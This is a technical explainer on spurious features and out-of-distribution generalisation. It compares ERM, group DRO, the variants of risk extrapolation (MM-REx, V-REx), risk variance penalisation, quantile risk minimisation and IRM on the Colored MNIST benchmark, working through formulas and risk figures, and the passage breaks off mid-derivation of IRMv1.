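# Risk-variance penalties for out-of-distribution generalisation: how REx differs from IRM on Colored MNIST

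## Why does ordinary training fail on Colored MNIST?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data distributed differently from its training data. Risk extrapolation (REx) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) both train classifiers for this by comparing several training datasets instead of pooling them. Both are commonly tested on Colored MNIST, a small image-classification task that adds colour to the handwritten digits of MNIST. The colour usually matches the label in training but usually contradicts it at test. Plain MNIST is very easy for a neural network, but a network trained in the ordinary way on the coloured version does much worse than random guessing on the test images.

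Colored MNIST is motivated by a problem seen in classifiers of photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that recognition systems identified cows correctly on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on a beach. If most cows in the training images are on grass, a classifier can score well in training by recognising the grass.

### Domains, risk and spurious features

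A domain is one source of data with its own distribution over inputs and labels: the photographs from one country, say, or the X-rays from one hospital. Many papers say "environment" instead. A model's risk on a domain is its average loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

where $e$ is the domain, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The loss used here is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and its unit is the nat. A model that gives both labels 50% on every image has a risk of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. That is a handy mark for judging the figures below.

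Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool the examples from all the training domains and look for the model with the lowest average loss over the pool. The usual justification assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the pool. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced both IRM and Colored MNIST, drop that assumption and set a harder target, the largest risk over every domain that might arise:

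$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes unsampled domains, so this maximum can't be computed from training data. The best available evidence is how the training domains differ, since a pattern that varies between them is unreliable in a new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling and shuffling the data destroys this evidence.

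A feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes between domains, as the grass in photos of cows does. A model is an invariant predictor if its output has the same statistical relation to the label in every domain considered. Invariance therefore depends on the set of domains, and a model that looks invariant across two training domains can fail to be invariant when a third is included.

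Domains can also differ through covariate shift, where some inputs become more common and others rarer, but any given input keeps the same label probabilities. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the paper that introduced REx, call changes in those label probabilities concept shift. Covariate shift is largely harmless when there is enough data covering every possible input. But Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, proved that a model can pick up spurious features under covariate shift alone. This can happen when the training inputs cover only part of the possible range, because a spurious feature may then accompany the real one in every example the model sees.

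### How the dataset works

Arjovsky and colleagues build three domains from MNIST, two for training and one for testing, by treating each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict in training and at test.
3. Set a colour code equal to the final label, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain.
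4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain ("the 80% domain"), 90% in the other ("the 90% domain"), and 10% in the test domain. This percentage is the domain's colour agreement. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) gives the usual sizes as 25,000 images for each training domain and 10,000 for the test domain. It also treats the dataset as having three adjustable parameters: the label noise (0.25), the average colour flip in training (0.15), and the gap between the two training domains (0.1). ERM fails because the average colour flip in training is smaller than the label noise.

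The colour depends on the label after 25% of labels have been flipped, so it carries information about the flip that the digit's shape does not. A classifier that recognises every digit correctly can recover the preliminary label, which matches the final label in 75% of images. Shape alone therefore allows at most 75% accuracy in any of the three domains.

In training, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does. A rule that predicts the label from colour alone is right on 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, or 85% of the pooled data. At test, the same rule is right only 10% of the time. The opposite rule would be right on 90% of test images, but ordinary training doesn't learn it because it is right on only 15% of the pooled training data.

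A model that sees the whole image can use both shape and colour. The two cues are independent given the label by construction, so the best prediction on the pooled data adds their log-odds. Shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.10, towards the label it indicates, and colour contributes ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73. Colour outweighs shape when they conflict, so the ideal ERM solution makes the same yes-or-no decision as the colour rule on every image, and shape changes only how confident the model is.

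The conflicting images also show why this is not covariate shift. When a digit's shape points to one label and its colour to the other, the colour is right 57% of the time in the 80% domain, 75% in the 90% domain and about 4% at test. Because the same image has different label probabilities in each domain, no fixed function of the full image can be calibrated (give correct probabilities) in all three. A function of shape alone can be, because the label follows the shape 75% of the time in every domain.

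The table gives the risks, in nats, of three idealised models fitted to the pooled training data. Any model that uses digit shape recognises it perfectly, and all three models' predicted probabilities are correct for the pooled data.

| Model | Risk, 80% domain | Risk, 90% domain | Risk, test domain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.509 | 0.336 | 1.724 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |
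| Colour and shape | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 | 10% |

The colour-only model assigns 85% probability to the label that matches the colour, so its risk in the 80% domain is −0.8 ln 0.85 − 0.2 ln 0.15 = 0.509. In the 90% domain the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the risk is 0.336. The shape-only model assigns 75% probability to the label that matches the shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain, so its risk is always 0.562. It has the highest training risk of the three models but by far the lowest test risk, and it is the only one whose test risk is below the 0.693 of a coin toss.

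### What ERM actually learns

Real networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training domains and averaged the results of ten runs. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 points. Both accuracies are somewhat above the 85% and 10% expected from classifying by colour alone. With 50,000 training images, the excess over 85% is too large to be chance, so the networks had presumably memorised some of the images that break the colour rule. That would also explain why they did not classify every test image by colour.

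For comparison, the same kind of network was trained on grayscale images. This "oracle" cannot use colour because its inputs contain none, and it reached 73.5% accuracy in training and 73.0% at test. It falls slightly short of 75% because it misreads some digits. A classifier that sorts a share $q$ of the digits into the right half gets $0.25 + 0.5q$ of the noisy labels right, so 73.0% corresponds to sorting about 96% of the digits correctly. The oracle is the realistic benchmark for any method that has to learn that colour is unreliable. Its accuracy also rules out the explanation that ERM fails because the shapes are too hard to learn from this much noisy data.

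Networks trained on coloured images still seem to learn the digit shapes. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reports a rerun of the original setup in which ERM networks scored 86.4% in training and 14.0% on the coloured test images. The same networks scored 71.0% on gray test digits, which by the formula above means they sorted about 92% of the digits correctly. So they had learned to read the digits nearly as well as the oracle, but colour influenced their predictions more than shape did, as expected from the log-odds of 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape.

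### Why minimising the worst training risk does not help

Since the target is a worst-case risk, a natural response is to minimise the worst risk that one can measure. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this. It replaces the average over the pool with the largest risk among the training groups,

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training groups, here the two training domains. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high past losses, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes.

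Using group DRO instead of ERM makes almost no difference on Colored MNIST. The worst training risk is 0.509 for the colour-only model, in the 80% domain, and 0.562 for the shape-only model. Group DRO therefore ranks colour above shape, as ERM does, although by a narrower margin. The model that uses both cues beats either of them, with a worst risk of 0.423, which falls to 0.415 if the model is refitted to the 80% domain alone.

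Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a predictor that minimises the worst risk across the training domains is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights. This remains true if one first subtracts a baseline from each domain's risk to allow for some domains being noisier than others. A weighted average of the two training risks is the risk on a mixture of the two datasets, and in every such mixture colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Shape is right only 75% of the time, so the best predictor for any mixture follows colour whenever the two cues conflict. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, which is far outside the range that mixing can produce.

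Experiments show no clear advantage for group DRO over ERM. On the standard task, Krueger and colleagues got 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test with group DRO. ERM got 17.1% at test, but group DRO's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the two methods have almost the same accuracy on the reversed-colour domain, at 10.2% for group DRO and 10.0% for ERM.

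Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), however, found a larger gap in *GRIT*, with ERM scoring 17.0% at test and group DRO 30.9%, which is still well below chance. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, so the absolute numbers are not directly comparable with those of networks trained from scratch. They also used four groups, one for each combination of label and training domain. No reweighting of those groups takes colour agreement below 80% either, so the 14-point gain probably has more to do with the path of training and when it stopped than with the exact solution of the worst-case problem.

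Group DRO would work with a better choice of groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the more usual grouping, in which each group is one combination of the label and the spurious attribute. Its example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. On Colored MNIST, this would mean grouping images by label and colour. The images with a misleading colour would then form their own groups, where the colour-only model has a risk of −ln 0.15, or 1.897 nats, against 0.562 for shape. When the four groups have equal weight, colour does not help predict the label, and the worst-case objective decisively favours shape.

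Zhou and colleagues make the general point with a small example of two groups, each of which mixes examples that support a spurious correlation with examples that break it. Group DRO can only raise the weight of a whole group, so emphasising the helpful examples in one group also emphasises others in that group that strengthen a second spurious correlation. No weighting of the two groups removes both correlations. The domains of Colored MNIST mix their examples in the same way.

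Bai and colleagues' results on Waterbirds show how much the grouping matters. With groups defined by bird and background, group DRO reached 79.8% accuracy on its worst group, against 52.7% for ERM. But someone must first identify the spurious feature and annotate it on every training image. A designer who already knew that color was the spurious feature in Colored MNIST could more simply convert the images to grayscale. The only grouping information REx and IRM use is which training domain each image came from, so they have to find the unreliable feature by comparing the domains.

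## How does REx use differences in risk to discourage reliance on colour?

Group DRO fails on Colored MNIST because no mixture of the two training domains has a colour agreement below 80%. REx extrapolates beyond that range using the difference in a model's risk between the two domains. The colour-only model has a higher risk in the 80% domain, where colour is less reliable, while the shape-only model has the same risk in both.

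*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes REx as having two aims, to reduce the training risks and to make them more similar. These aims can conflict, since improving the domain with the lowest risk widens the gap between domains. Equal risk across groups, such as men and women, was already one proposed definition of fairness. Krueger and colleagues used equal risk to generalise to new domains.

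### Extrapolating the test risk

Take any fixed model and let $p$ be the colour agreement, which is the only thing that differs between the domains. If $R_{\text{match}}$ is the model's average loss on images whose colour matches the label, and $R_{\text{clash}}$ its average loss on the others, then

$$R(p) = p\,R_{\text{match}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{clash}}.$$

This is a straight line in $p$. Two points fix a line, so the two training risks determine the risk at every other colour agreement, including the 10% of the test domain:

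$$R(0.1) = R(0.8) + 7\,[R(0.8) - R(0.9)] = 8\,R(0.8) - 7\,R(0.9).$$

For the colour-only model, this gives 8 × 0.509 − 7 × 0.336 = 1.72, which is its actual test risk. The same calculation gives 1.38 for the model that uses both cues. The shape-only model has the same risk in both training domains, so its forecast stays at 0.562. The calculation uses no test images. It multiplies any error in the measured risks by 7 or 8, but with 25,000 images per domain, the standard error of the colour-only forecast is only about 0.04 nats.

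The forecast depends on the assumption that the test domain differs from the training domains in the same way that they differ from each other, but to a greater degree. Krueger and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It holds in Colored MNIST by construction, but nobody could confirm it from the two training domains alone.

### MM-REx: a worst case with negative weights

Minimax REx (MM-REx) extends group DRO's worst case to a wider range of weighted sums of the training risks. The weights still add up to 1, but each can fall to a floor $w_{\min}$, which may be below zero:

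$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f) = \max_{\substack{\sum_e w_e = 1 \\ w_e \ge w_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^{m} w_e R_e(f) = (1 - m\,w_{\min}) \max_e R_e(f) + w_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f),$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains. To get the closed form on the right, first give every domain the minimum weight. That uses up $m\,w_{\min}$ of the total and leaves $1 - m\,w_{\min}$, and the sum is largest if all of the remainder goes to the domain with the highest risk.

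A floor of zero gives group DRO. A floor of $1/m$ forces all the weights to be equal, which is ERM when the domains are the same size. With two domains, the larger risk is the mean plus half the gap, so the objective becomes

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - w_{\min}\right) |R_1 - R_2|.$$

With two domains, MM-REx is the average risk plus a penalty on the absolute difference between the two risks. This doesn't hold for three or more domains, because MM-REx gives the same weight to every domain except the one with the highest risk, whereas a penalty on all the pairwise absolute differences would weight each domain by the rank of its risk.

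Lowering the floor without limit forces the risks to be equal. For a negative floor, the closed form rearranges to

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}} = \max_e R_e + |w_{\min}| \sum_{e=1}^{m} \left(\max_{d} R_d - R_e\right).$$

No term in the sum is negative, and if the highest and lowest risks differ by $\varepsilon$, one term equals $\varepsilon$. The objective therefore goes to infinity for any model with unequal risks. It stays finite for a model with equal risks, and such a model always exists, because assigning each label a probability of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.693 in every environment.

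### Why negative weights can imply negative probabilities

Weighted risks still correspond to mixed datasets when some weights are negative. For example, a weight of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain gives a colour agreement of 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. This combination is a valid distribution and matches the test domain.

Swapping the weights, to −7 on the 80% domain and 8 on the 90% domain, gives a colour agreement of 1.6. Colour would then match the label in 160% of images and contradict it in −60%, which is impossible in a real dataset. This is a quasiprobability distribution, whose values add up to 1 although some are negative. MM-REx with a floor of −7 includes both combinations in its worst case. A negative floor covers colour agreements from $0.8 - 0.1|w_{\min}|$ to $0.9 + 0.1|w_{\min}|$, and the upper end becomes impossible once the floor drops below −1.

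Krueger and colleagues illustrate the same point with two binary input features and four training domains. The first feature equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the four domains cover all the pairings. With a floor of −0.5 on the domain weights, extrapolating towards the domain at (0.6, 0.9) gives 0.8 for the first feature and 1.7 for the second. A new domain could plausibly have the first value, but the second is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

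The objective is still an ordinary number in these cases, because it is a weighted sum of measured risks. But optimisation can get harder, because a sum with negative weights may not be convex even if each training risk is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). Krueger and colleagues leave open how the negative probabilities affect the solutions.

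If the objective were the fixed combination $8R(0.8) - 7R(0.9)$ on a finite training set, a large network could memorise images from the 90% domain with the wrong label and push the total down without limit. MM-REx avoids this by minimising the maximum over all the allowed weightings. These include putting all the weight on either domain, so the objective can never fall below the largest training risk.

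### V-REx: the variance of the risks

The form that most people use is V-REx, which replaces the worst case by a variance penalty:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ ranges from zero to infinity, and setting it to zero gives ERM when the domains are of equal size. The penalty depends only on the average loss on each domain, so V-REx needs little more computation than ordinary training.

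The variance is half the mean squared difference over all pairs of risks. Expanding the square shows why:

$$\frac{1}{2m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (R_i - R_j)^2 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i^2 - \left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m).$$

The pairs include each risk paired with itself, which adds nothing to the sum. For two domains, the variance is $(R_1 - R_2)^2/4$. On Colored MNIST, MM-REx and V-REx therefore both penalise the gap between the two risks, MM-REx through its absolute value and V-REx through its square.

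V-REx also forces the risks to be equal in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. If the largest gap between two risks is $\varepsilon$, their variance is at least $\varepsilon^2/(2m)$, so the objective grows without bound as $\beta$ increases unless $\varepsilon$ is zero.

Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and suspect that its smoother gradient is the reason. The absolute value in MM-REx has a sharp corner at zero, so the gradient jumps whenever the two domains swap places as the worse one, whereas the gradient of V-REx changes gradually as the risks approach each other.

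Penalty weights from different papers may not be directly comparable. The formula above adds the risks, but some later authors average them, which makes the penalty $m$ times as strong relative to the rest of the loss for the same $\beta$.

### Why equal risks remove colour

Start with a model that sees only colour. It assigns a logit of $a$ to the label that matches the colour, so its risk is

$$R(p) = \ln(1 + e^{-a}) + (1 - p)\,a.$$

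The first term is the same in every domain, so the training risks differ by $R(0.8) - R(0.9) = 0.1a$. The colour-only model fitted to the pooled data has $a = 1.73$, so its risks differ by 0.173. A colour-only model can equalise its risks only if $a = 0$, which means it ignores colour and gives each label a probability of 50% on every image.

Real networks also see the digit's shape, and could conceivably combine the cues so that the risks come out equal while colour still helps. On the full population, the straight-line property rules this out for the best equal-risk model:

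1. If a model has the same risk at 80% and 90% colour agreement, its line is flat. Its risk is then the same at every colour agreement, including 50%.
2. At 50%, colour is a fair coin flip that reveals nothing about the label. The lowest possible risk there belongs to the shape-only model, at 0.562.
3. Every equal-risk model therefore has a risk of at least 0.562 in every domain.
4. The shape-only model has equal risks and achieves 0.562. Cross-entropy has a unique best set of predicted probabilities, so no other equal-risk model does as well.

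REx needs both low average risk and equal risks across domains. Random guessing also gives equal risks, as do many worse models, so equality alone would not make the model rely on shape. The proof assumes that the risks are exact, that the model can recognise every digit, and that the domains differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. A network trained on a finite sample meets neither of the first two conditions perfectly.

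### Why some training risks have to rise

Switching from the model that uses both cues to the shape-only model raises the risk in both training domains and almost doubles it in the 90% domain, so the switch is a failure by the usual standards of training.

The sacrifice is unavoidable. Accuracy, like risk, is linear in colour agreement, so test accuracy is 8 times the accuracy in the 80% domain minus 7 times the accuracy in the 90% domain. No model can exceed 80% in the 80% domain, so a model that beats chance at test must score below 84.3% in the 90% domain, where following colour would score 90%.

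The gradient of V-REx shows how training makes the sacrifice:

$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^{m} \left[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar{R})\right] \nabla R_e,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the training risks. The bracket is the weight on each domain. It exceeds 1 for domains with above-average risk, and it turns negative for a domain whose risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the average. From then on, that domain's term pushes its risk up. With two domains and $\beta = 100$, this happens once the gap exceeds 0.02 nats.

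Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the same property as a defect. They train language models on prompts with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions, alongside open-ended versions that only a less reliable automatic judge can score. A variance penalty can close the gap in risk between the two by making the model worse on the checkable prompts. They instead hold the risk on the checkable prompts fixed as a target and adjust only the risk on the open-ended prompts towards it.

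That repair makes sense if the low-risk domain is the trustworthy one, but on Colored MNIST it would leave the model relying on colour. With the 90% domain as the fixed target, neither domain would ever get a negative weight, so the solution would be the best model for some mixture of the training domains. In every such mixture, colour predicts the label better than shape does.

### What happens as the penalty grows

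With two domains, the weights in the gradient always add up to 2. Setting the gradient to zero therefore gives the same solution as ordinary training on a single domain with colour agreement

$$p^* = 0.85 - 0.025\,\beta\,[R(0.8) - R(0.9)].$$

V-REx in effect trains on a hypothetical domain, and a larger penalty moves that domain further from the real ones. The table gives the exact solutions for an idealised model that classifies every digit correctly and can use both shape and colour.

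| $\beta$ | Effective colour agreement $p^*$ | Risk, 80% domain | Risk, 90% domain | Risk, test domain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 | 10% |
| 100 | 69.4% | 0.438 | 0.376 | 0.874 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 0.558 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 75% |

Test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75% at a $\beta$ of about 47, where $p^*$ falls to 75% and shape starts to outweigh colour. At $\beta = 100$ the model follows shape on every image, but its test risk is still worse than 0.693, the risk of giving each label a probability of 50%, because it is overconfident. When shape and colour indicate the same label, the model gives that label a probability of 87%, but in the test domain it is correct only 25% of the time. A much larger penalty is needed to make the model's probabilities reliable as well as its decisions.

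Krueger and colleagues trained real networks for 500 epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta$ at 0, 100 and 10,000, then plotted their accuracy and risk over a range of colour agreements. The lines became flatter as $\beta$ increased, as expected if the networks relied less on colour. The network trained with $\beta = 100$ had the lowest worst-case training risk, so it would score better under group DRO than the network with flatter lines at $\beta = 10{,}000$.

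In the idealised model, the worst training risk is slightly lower at $\beta = 0$ (0.423) than at $\beta = 100$ (0.438). Overfitting may explain why the order was different for the networks. Either way, the worst training risk is a poor guide to choosing the penalty here, because minimising it would select a smaller penalty than the one that removes reliance on colour.

### Penalising the standard deviation instead

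V-REx started as a practical substitute for MM-REx, without a derivation from the same worst-case argument. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, supplied a closer link by replacing the variance with its square root. Their objective, RVP, is

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(f) = \bar{R}(f) + k\,s(f), \qquad s(f) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)}.$$

This too is a worst case over weighted sums of risks. Let the weights add up to 1, let them be negative if necessary, and require only that they stay close to equal:

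$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} \left(w_e - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2 \le \frac{k^2}{m}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest weighted sum under this condition is exactly $\bar{R} + k\,s$. Geometrically, $k$ sets the radius of a ball of weightings around the plain average.

With two domains, $s$ is half the absolute gap between the two risks, and RVP with $k = 1 - 2w_{\min}$ is identical to MM-REx. With more domains, each model has a $k$ that makes the two objectives equal, but this value may differ between models, so a single $k$ does not reproduce MM-REx for all of them.

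On Colored MNIST, shape outweighs colour in the idealised model once $k$ exceeds 2. Colour has no influence at $k = 7$, or equivalently at a floor of −3. The weights are then 4 on the 80% domain and −3 on the 90% domain, which give a colour agreement of 50%.

With a finite $\beta$, V-REx never completely eliminates reliance on colour. Adding a small colour logit to the shape-only model lowers its average training risk and widens the gap between its training risks, both in proportion to the logit. The variance grows with the square of the logit, so for a small enough logit the drop in average risk always exceeds the penalty. Penalising the standard deviation instead can cancel the drop completely, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap.

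Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach the same conclusion about V-REx using a theory based on the physics of phase transitions. They analyse a simple model in which a feature's influence is the product of two trained weights. Strengthening the variance penalty gradually reduces a spurious feature's influence, but no finite penalty removes it completely. Their experiments with this model and with small neural networks showed the same gradual decline. On Colored MNIST, the remaining influence matters little if the penalty is large. At $\beta = 10{,}000$, the test risk is 0.568, compared with 0.562 when using shape alone.

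### Choosing the penalty by confidence level

Xie and colleagues also proposed a statistical rule for choosing $k$, which assumes that the training domains are random draws from a larger population of domains. For a fixed model and a large number of domains, setting $k = 1.96/\sqrt{m}$ makes $\bar{R} + k\,s$ exceed the population's average risk with about 97.5% probability.

They tried the rule on PACS, a benchmark of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Training on three of these domains gives $k = 1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$. With art paintings held out, RVP scored 87.4% on its worst domain and ERM scored 86.6%, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 1.8 and 1.6 points, so the difference is no real evidence of an improvement. Both figures also use the best result reached at any point in training.

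For the two training domains of Colored MNIST, the rule gives $k = 1.39$, which is below 2, so the idealised model would still rely on colour and get 10% accuracy at test. The rule guards against misjudging the average domain, but the test domain is far from average. For any model that does worse in the 80% domain than in the 90% domain, the test risk is 15 standard deviations above the mean training risk.

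Xie and colleagues then tested RVP on Colored MNIST, across nine colour-flip rates from 10% to 90%. To see whether a network used the digit, they compared the normal task with one where they flipped half the labels, which makes the digit useless. IRM, V-REx and RVP did better when the digit was informative, while ERM and group DRO did not. This comparison also used the best accuracy during 500 epochs, so it shows that the first three methods can learn to use shape but not that a user could tell when to stop training.

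In a further experiment, the researchers tested equality on its own. They dropped the aim of low risk and pushed both training risks towards a common target, first 0.5 and later 5,000. The best accuracy was almost the same with informative and useless digits, so the networks had evidently ignored shape. One network followed colour, and a later one predicted the opposite of what colour indicated. This is compatible with the proof above, which concerns the equal-risk model with the lowest risk. Only a terrible model could meet a target of 5,000, and a target of 0.5 is below 0.562, the lowest risk an equal-risk model can reach on the full population.

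### Risk quantiles

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) instead minimise the risk that a model will stay below in, say, 90% of new domains. They treat domains as random draws, so each model has a distribution of risks, and this threshold is a quantile of that distribution. The quantile level $\alpha$ sets how cautious the method is. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 minimises the median risk, and setting it to 1 minimises the worst-case risk.

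In practice, the algorithm computes the training risks, fits a smooth curve to their distribution and takes the quantile from that curve. The smoothing is essential because without it, no quantile could exceed the largest training risk, and $\alpha = 1$ would amount to group DRO. The smooth curve's tail extends beyond the observed risks, and it extends further when they are more spread out.

If the curve is Gaussian, the objective is

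$$\hat{\mu}_f + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat{\sigma}_f,$$

where $\hat{\mu}_f$ and $\hat{\sigma}_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is RVP with another way of choosing the multiplier, apart from dividing by $m - 1$ instead of $m$ in the variance.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the multiplier goes to infinity and the risks become equal. The proof compares the solution with any equal-risk model $f_0$. Since $f_0$ has no spread, its objective is just its mean risk, and the solution must do at least as well. Rearranging gives

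$$\hat{\sigma}_{f} \le \frac{\hat{\mu}_{f_0} - \mu_*}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)},$$

where $\mu_*$ is the lowest mean risk that any model can achieve. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the solution's mean risk never exceeds that of the best equal-risk model.

Eastwood and colleagues also derive the conversion to V-REx, which for a given model is $\beta = m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\hat{\sigma}_f$. A fixed $\alpha$ therefore acts like a $\beta$ that keeps growing as the risks converge, which also shows why a standard-deviation penalty, unlike a variance penalty, can fully equalise the risks.

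The probability interpretation works best with many domains. In a simulated regression task with 1,000 training domains, the model trained for each quantile had the lowest test risk at that quantile, and quantile estimates got worse with fewer domains. The researchers also trained animal classifiers on photographs from 243 camera traps and tested them on 48 others. Compared with ERM, training with $\alpha = 0.99$ reduced the highest risk on any test camera from 5.25 to 3.55 and the average risk from 1.31 to 0.99.

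On Colored MNIST, raising $\alpha$ made accuracy more consistent across levels of agreement between colour and label, until the network relied on shape. Worst-case training risk was lowest at $\alpha = 0.5$, which means no penalty when there are two domains. This result matches the idealised calculation but differs from the plot in which $\beta = 100$ did best.

With only two training domains, however, $\alpha$ can't be read literally as a probability. In the idealised model with the Gaussian form, shape outweighs colour once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.92, but $\alpha$ must reach about 0.9999996 to remove colour completely. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the probability interpretation is less precise with few domains, and that it requires the training and test domains to be independent draws from the same population. Colored MNIST's test domain is deliberately reversed, so $\alpha$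 is only another way to set the strength of the penalty there.

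## How does the IRM penalty differ from a penalty on risk variance?

Every form of REx uses one number per domain, the average loss, whereas IRM compares the classifiers that would be best in each domain. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain.

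Under cross-entropy, the best classifier gives the true probability of the label for each value of the features. The same classifier can therefore be best in every domain only if those probabilities are the same in each. This is true of shape, which predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training domains, but not of colour, which does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

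### IRM as a two-level problem

Written out, IRM is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The outer level minimises total risk. The inner level requires that no other classifier on the same features have lower risk than $w$ in any domain. The outer level is needed because a representation that maps every image to the same value also satisfies the inner constraint when the labels are balanced, although it carries no information about the label.

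The problem is hard to solve directly. Each change to Φ changes the best classifier in every domain, so an exact method would have to refit all the classifiers at every training step. In practice, people train IRMv1, which simplifies the problem in four ways.

### Four steps from IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty by adding a term $\lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ to each domain's risk, where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$. With a finite $\lambda$, the solution can violate the constraint somewhat if that lowers the risk enough.

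**The classifier becomes linear.** For a linear classifier and squared-error loss, a formula gives the best $w$ in each domain, but the squared distance from $w$ to that optimum is a poor choice of $\mathbb{D}$. Take a regression with one stable and one spurious feature, and a representation that multiplies the spurious feature by $c$. As $c$ shrinks, each domain's best classifier needs a larger coefficient on that feature to compensate. The distance therefore grows without bound as $c$ approaches 0, which is the desired solution. The squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ avoids this problem because it varies smoothly with $c$, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. However, restricting the classifier to be linear means that the test now covers only linear alternatives to $w$, which turns out to be the most serious of the four losses.

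IRM fixes the classifier $w$ at a single number so that training cannot make the penalty vanish without improving the model. If $w$ were free, multiplying the features by a small number γ and dividing $w$ by γ would leave every prediction unchanged but multiply the penalty by γ². Fixing $w$ does not reduce the range of available models, because the representation can absorb the scale. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) states that, for a single-output model, if a nonzero slope $w$ with representation Φ solves the problem, then so does a slope of 1 with representation $w\Phi$.

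It may seem odd that one number can replace a whole vector of classifier weights. Arjovsky and colleagues justify this for linear models with a theorem. A linear predictor $v$ can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes as the whole prediction is scaled. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves the matching result for nonlinear representations, that linear classifiers of any dimension admit exactly the same predictors as a single scale.

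However, the condition is not convex. The zero predictor always satisfies it, since rescaling zero changes nothing. For squared-error loss, each domain's condition describes an ellipsoid in the space of predictors. These ellipsoids can intersect in several separate pieces, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

**The squared gradient carries over to other losses.** For any convex loss, a zero gradient means that the scale is already the best one. This gives the final objective,

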